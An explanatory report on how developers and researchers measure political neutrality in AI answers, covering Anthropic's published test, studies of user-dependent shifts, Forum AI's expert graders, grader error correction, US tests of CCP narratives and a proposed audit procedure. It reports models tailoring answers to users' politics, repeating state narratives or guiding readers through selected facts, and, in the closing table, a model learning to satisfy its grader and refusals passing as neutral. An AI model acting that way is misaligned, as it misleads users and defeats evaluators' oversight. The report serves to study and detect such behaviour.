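In Anthropic's favour, it published the prompts and the grader's instructions, so outsiders can repeat the test, and two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude in the first results. It is also working with three outside organisations on a broader review of how its models handle free expression. But publishing the prompts makes it easier for any company to train on them.

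An independent repeat of an evaluation needs to be large enough to be useful. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, looked for details of the 99% score but found no number of pairs, named grader or margin of error in the pages it checked. It then ran 36 pairs with a judge from outside Anthropic, which rated two Claude models as even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. Even a perfect score on 36 pairs is compatible with a true rate of about 90%, so this test can't confirm or refute a claim of 99%.

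### Tests that vary the user

Both company tests use single questions and vary the slant of the prompt. But a model may also adapt to the user, as ChatGPT did slightly in the Princeton election study. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 longer conversations with six AI systems. Scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two automated judges from different developers scored the replies, and Timoneda validated their scores against human coding.

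On abortion, GPT's answers shifted toward the views of whichever user it was talking to, while Grok's shifted only for conservatives. Claude's answers took a position for 35% of strongly conservative users and almost no one else.

A grader that does well at one political measurement may do worse at another. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used three models as judges to place answers on a left-right scale. The judges' scores had rank correlations of at least 0.91 for answers to users who had revealed nothing about themselves. The correlations were only 0.38 to 0.76 for how far an answer moved after the user disclosed an identity and an opinion. A developer who wants to measure such shifts should validate the grader on them.

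### Forum AI's expert standards

Goldfarb and colleagues tried to build graders from expert judgment, starting with news and politics. Forum AI recruited senior people from intelligence analysis, foreign policy, journalism, law, economics and universities, and set up a bipartisan advisory board. Forum AI favours people whose work involves having their conclusions challenged. Before joining a panel, candidates judge a mix of already scored cases and ambiguous ones, and Forum AI gives more weight to how carefully they reason than to whether they reach its answer.

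Interviewers then showed the experts AI answers and asked what had led them to each verdict and what would have changed it. This may draw out more tacit knowledge than a questionnaire about general principles. The interviews took several hundred hours across all of Forum AI's subjects. Experts from different professions tended to work in a similar order. They first decided what kind of response the prompt called for, then looked at how the answer handled the prompt's assumptions, checked it against their field's standards, and finally judged it as a whole.

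A small internal team turned the transcripts into written standards and revised them until other experts could apply them consistently. For neutrality, the standards form a flowchart that starts with the type of prompt. Purely factual questions are one type, and these are others:

| Type of prompt | Rent-cap example | What a neutral answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | "Write a speech in favour of scrapping the cap" | Argues that side faithfully; a refusal fails |
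| Loaded | "Why are tenant activists allowed to destroy our housing supply?" | Corrects the false assumption without overcorrecting |
| Normative | "Should the city keep the cap?" | Presents the positions in a balanced way without steering the user |
| Open-ended | "Is the rent-cap debate more complicated than it looks?" | Backs up any talk of nuance with real complexity and doesn't use it to cover for one side |

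Other rules cover uneven attribution and false balance. Each rule comes with examples that pass and fail, and a test in which the rater swaps or removes words. In the rent-cap answers, for instance, a rater could replace "activists claim" with "landlords claim" and ask whether the sentence still seems fair.

#### Labels and results

Two experts labelled each prompt and answer as neutral or not, without seeing each other's verdicts, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. If an answer failed, they also labelled its lean as left, right or neither. Forum AI sends deeper disputes, which it calls "reasonable pluralism", to a larger group that can decide by majority vote. Engineers adjusted the automated graders on one set of labelled answers and tested them on another:

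| Judgment on the test set | Agreement between two experts (alpha, 95% interval) | Grader compared with the final expert labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral or not | 0.72 (0.60–0.83) | 0.86 |
| Direction of lean | 0.65 (0.51–0.78) | 0.79 |
| Type of source cited | 0.83 (0.76–0.89) | 0.81 |
| State-controlled source or not | 0.69 (0.52–0.83) | 0.97 |

Forum AI had set minimums of 0.67 for alpha and 0.70 for F1. Agreement on lean fell just short of the alpha minimum, and the interval for neutrality extends below it. An alpha of 0.72 here means the experts disagreed on roughly one answer in eight. The F1 of 0.79 for lean weights larger categories more heavily and drops to 0.73 if all three count equally. The neutrality result is still encouraging, because the experts agreed much more than BABE's trained students did on single sentences, and the grader matched the experts' final verdicts fairly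 well.

Goldfarb and colleagues also tested whether a capable model could manage without the experts. They gave two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, a short description of the task and some examples without labels, and let each build a grader and revise it once. This comparison covered only the quality of cited sources:

| Agreement with experts | Expert-guided Claude | Claude alone | Codex alone |
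|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of sources (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Detection of bad sources (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking of whole answers by sourcing (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error on a 100-point scale | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

The expert-guided grader did better on every measure, but the comparison favoured it. The experts had their own definition of a bad source, which included commercial content and outlets writing outside their main field, and the other graders weren't given that definition. A fairer comparison would be with a model that gets the experts' written standards but no further tuning. If it did equally well, a developer could skip much of the engineering. The paper claims that prompt engineering can't replace expert reasoning, but this experiment doesn't establish that. Nobody compared the graders on neutrality.

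#### What the study leaves open

Only two experts labelled each item, so one person's habits could affect the results considerably. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that another equally qualified panel might set different standards, and haven't tested one. They also didn't have crowd raters label the same answers, so the study can't show that experts were necessary. A crowd with the same flowchart might have done as well.

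All five authors work for Forum AI, which sells evaluations and so benefits if AI companies decide they need outside experts. It also keeps its test prompts secret to stop developers from training on them, which makes its results harder to check than Anthropic's.

The validated graders do not yet cover factual accuracy, so an answer that gives the wrong permit figures in balanced language could pass as neutral. The final labels also do not show disagreements about values, although Goldfarb and colleagues plan to record such ambiguity.

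### What a grader's accuracy means in everyday use

A grader's results on a test set can be misleading if faulty answers are much rarer in everyday use. About 100 of the roughly 160 answers in Forum AI's neutrality test went on to the check for lean, which is only for answers that fail. Forum AI deliberately included extra examples of rare categories, which is sensible for testing but makes faults more common than they are in everyday use.

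Averaged over neutral and non-neutral answers, the grader was right about 85% of the time. Suppose it catches 85% of the non-neutral answers and wrongly flags 15% of the neutral ones. If 100 of 1,000 everyday answers are non-neutral, it will flag 85 of them along with 135 neutral ones. Only 39% of its flags will be correct, and a developer who uses the share of flagged answers to measure bias will report a rate of 22% instead of 10%.

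A developer who knows the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate FA can correct the estimate:

true rate = (share flagged − FA) / (H − FA)

The corrected figure here is (0.22 − 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.15), or 10%. The correction is valid only if the grader makes errors at the same rates in everyday use as in the test, so experts have to keep checking new answers.

### Official tests of state narratives

The US government runs a narrower political test, which measures how often Chinese models repeat the positions of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). In 2025 the State and Commerce Departments were scoring models with a standard set of questions in Chinese and English, according to Pakistan Today (2025). That September the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation which found that three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as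 many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as US models did.

Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* says the test had 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. The underlying rates were low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, compared with 2% to 3% for US models.

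CAISI expanded the questions for its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI reports a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model aligns with when it answers a question. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the effect. CAISI warns that these scores aren't comparable with those in its DeepSeek report.

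These scores depend on who listed the talking points and who decided whether an answer aligned with them. CAISI's published summaries omit those details and refer readers to the full DeepSeek report for the method. Before relying on a score, a developer should check in that report what the labelling rules were, whether agreement was measured, and whether a true statement can count as a talking point. The government also has an interest in the outcome. The Commerce Secretary presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates".

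Tests from outside the US government use broader definitions. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) counts an answer as leaning toward China if it agrees with official positions, describes the government positively by Western liberal standards, or favours government authority on questions of value. This definition mixes facts with values, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean a model gives false information. Ozerov also found that some Chinese models openly criticise the Chinese government.

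*Guided Intelligence*, a study by Colville, Yang and colleagues funded by a Swedish government agency, examined models from ten companies, including some that outside developers had built on Chinese models. All of them showed some of what the Chinese government calls information guidance, which includes selecting facts as well as refusing to answer. Earlier tests had found such guidance even in versions that developers had altered to remove censorship. A grader that checks only for refusals would pass answers that guide readers through the selection of facts.

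### One loaded prompt from panel to audit

The following procedure combines these methods to evaluate answers to the loaded question about the rent cap. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the pass marks are proposals.

1. **Set up the panel.** Two housing economists with different politics separately list the facts that an answer needs, with sources, and then compare lists. They should agree on the figures for permits and rents, in the city and in neighbouring towns. A third economist settles factual disputes. Supporters and opponents of the cap will judge whether answers describe their side fairly.

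2. **Write the standard.** The prompt is loaded, so the answer must correct the claim that the cap destroyed the housing supply without claiming that the cap did no harm. It must not mock the user or amplify the slant, and it must attribute both sides' arguments in the same way. A wrong figure or a missing comparison with neighbouring towns fails the answer outright. This answer would pass:

> Permits for new flats fell by 20% over two years, and by 15% in neighbouring towns. The cap may have discouraged some building, but these figures don't show that it destroyed the housing supply. Tenants' rents rose by 5%, compared with 12% in neighbouring towns. Opponents argue that the city needs more flats, and supporters argue that current tenants need protection.

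3. **Prepare test answers.** One prompt can't validate a grader, so the developer collects 200 loaded prompts, half slanted each way, and has experts list the facts for each topic. Every prompt gets one sound answer and one with a planted fault. For the rent cap, the faulty version could leave out the neighbouring towns or overcorrect by stating that the cap had no effect on building.

4. **Collect expert labels.** Two experts who did not write the standard label all 400 answers independently. They should reach an alpha of at least 0.67 and each catch at least 90% of the planted faults. At the earlier estimate of $23.50 per judgment, this costs $18,800. People on each side of the issue separately rate the fairness of the sound answers, and the two sides' averages should be within 0.1 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1.

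5. **Tune and test the grader.** The developer adjusts the grader on half of the prompts and tests it on the other half. It should catch at least 90 of the 100 faulty answers and flag no more than 10 of the 100 sound ones. Even then, the 95% interval for the hit rate runs from about 83% to 94%. The developer should also compare results for liberal and conservative prompts, and test more of both if the hit rates differ by over 10 points.

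6. **Audit the grader every month.** Suppose the grader judges 10,000 real answers to loaded prompts, and 10% are faulty. At the error rates above, it passes 8,200 answers, of which about 100 are faulty. Experts who check 200 of the passed answers, without seeing the grader's verdicts, should find two or three faults. Seven or more would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so the developer should then stop relying on the grader and retest it. The experts should also check 100 flagged answers, about half of which should prove faulty.

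Several other signs call for action before the next audit:

| Sign of failure | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels split along political lines | The standard contains a value judgment | Take it out of the standard and report each side's ratings separately |
| Two graders agree with each other but not with the experts | A shared blind spot | Add planted faults of that kind and retest both |
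| Vague answers and refusals pass | The standard rewards caution | Require the answer to address the question |
| Scores rise while audits find as many faults as before | The model has learned to satisfy the grader | Use new prompts and keep them out of training |
| Reversing the prompt's slant changes the verdict on an equivalent answer | The grader is slanted | Correct the instructions or change the grader |

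A new version of the model or the grader requires a new test, and the list of facts needs a review date. When the city publishes its next permit figures, the grader will start marking correct answers wrong until the economists update the list.
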